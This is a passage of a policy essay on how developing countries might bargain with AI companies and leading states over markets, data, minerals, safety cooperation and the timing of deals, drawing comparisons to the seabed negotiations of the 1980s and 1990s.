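
AI companies already sell to most of the world. Dennis and colleagues point out that software spreads more easily than machinery, and that growing populations and incomes make developing countries attractive markets. India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, more than any country except the United States, according to The Decoder. Chinese companies also release models that anyone can download. In a discussion that Brookings summarised, some participants thought these releases had helped other countries more than China's diplomacy had.

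This is a good argument against spending scarce aid money on chatbot subscriptions, but it is weaker for people without a reliable internet connection. It also concerns only the use of AI. An Indian student who uses ChatGPT every day has no share in OpenAI's profits and no influence over what it builds next.

Wider use can also make a country more dependent on foreign suppliers. American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main AI chat sites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 per cent, according to an analysis by the think tank RAND cited by the Third World Network. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a choice between closed American systems and downloadable Chinese ones, neither of which most countries fully control. Brookings reports that after Washington held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many governments in Pax Silica,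 an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals, wanted reassurance about their access to leading American models.

A downloaded model is safer in this respect because nobody can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers. But the country needs those computers, and the developer may not release the next version. Chatham House suggests that countries pool their computing power and expertise. Unlike cash or cheap subscriptions, this would address dependence directly, but they would still have to buy most of their chips from abroad.

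### What developing states could offer or withhold

The Group of 77's main assets at the seabed talks were mine sites and passage through straits. AI companies need neither, so developing states would have to bargain with other things.

**Markets** give large countries some power. India could tax AI services, or favour companies that train local engineers. But it abolished a 6 per cent levy on foreign companies' online advertising income in April 2025, while seeking a trade deal with the United States. If even India gives way under trade pressure, a small country acting alone is unlikely to do better.

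**Data** are worth most before anyone hands them over. Companies already hold copies of much of the public internet and will not give them back, but governments can still set terms for new hospital records or recordings in languages that existing models handle badly. A company that finds the terms too strict may leave a language out, which would hurt the people who speak it.

**Minerals** matter because chips and data centres need secure supplies of them. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the day after the leaders met in New Delhi, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan joined in June. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, see a trend of poorer countries offering their resources, land and populations to help AI companies grow. These countries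 may get something valuable in return, but each negotiates for itself, as Nauru and Tonga did with their mining contractor, and a country with nothing to sell is left out.

Votes in the General Assembly can create a forum like the Global Dialogue, but they cannot make the United States or China pay. Malaysia won votes there on Antarctica, but the Assembly did not gain control of the continent. The seabed coalition could bargain through a package deal, but no current AI negotiation links something developing states want to something the leading states need from them.

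**Cooperation on safety** could become that second element. A government that wants to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists needs other countries to enforce export controls, protect model weights and follow common safety standards. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety rules. This leverage would last longer than the leverage data provides, since the leading states would need the cooperation every year. But it belongs mainly to countries with large data centres or a role in the chip trade. A poor country that refused to help stop AI-enabled attacks might also well suffer one itself.

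Rivalry between the leading states may help more, because a country that both sides are courting can ask each of them for computing power, training or better terms. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in the discussion at Brookings saw few clear commitments in it so far.

### Whether to bargain now

There are two reasons to start early. First, some of these assets may lose value. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could take away poor countries' advantage in cheap labour, and with it a path to industrialisation that others have used. Second, a promise to share is easier to obtain while those making it expect it to cost little.

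Buchanan and Tullock's argument that uncertainty helps people agree is less convincing for AI, as it was for the seabed. Although nobody knows how large AI's profits will be, it is already clear that the leading companies are American and Chinese.

An early promise may still not last. The Group of 77 won its seabed terms in 1982 but gave up most of its control in 1994. OpenAI dropped its limit on investors' returns before there were large returns to limit. Both promises came early enough, but the people meant to benefit could not enforce them.

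Developing states should therefore bargain now, but mainly for things they can use at once. Dennis and colleagues consider digital infrastructure and applications for development promising and low-risk, and a country keeps its cables and trained engineers even if its partner later withdraws. For money that may come later, a percentage of profits is safer than a fixed sum or a limit on output. Starting some payments immediately, however small, would also help, because a company or government would then have to stop paying in public.
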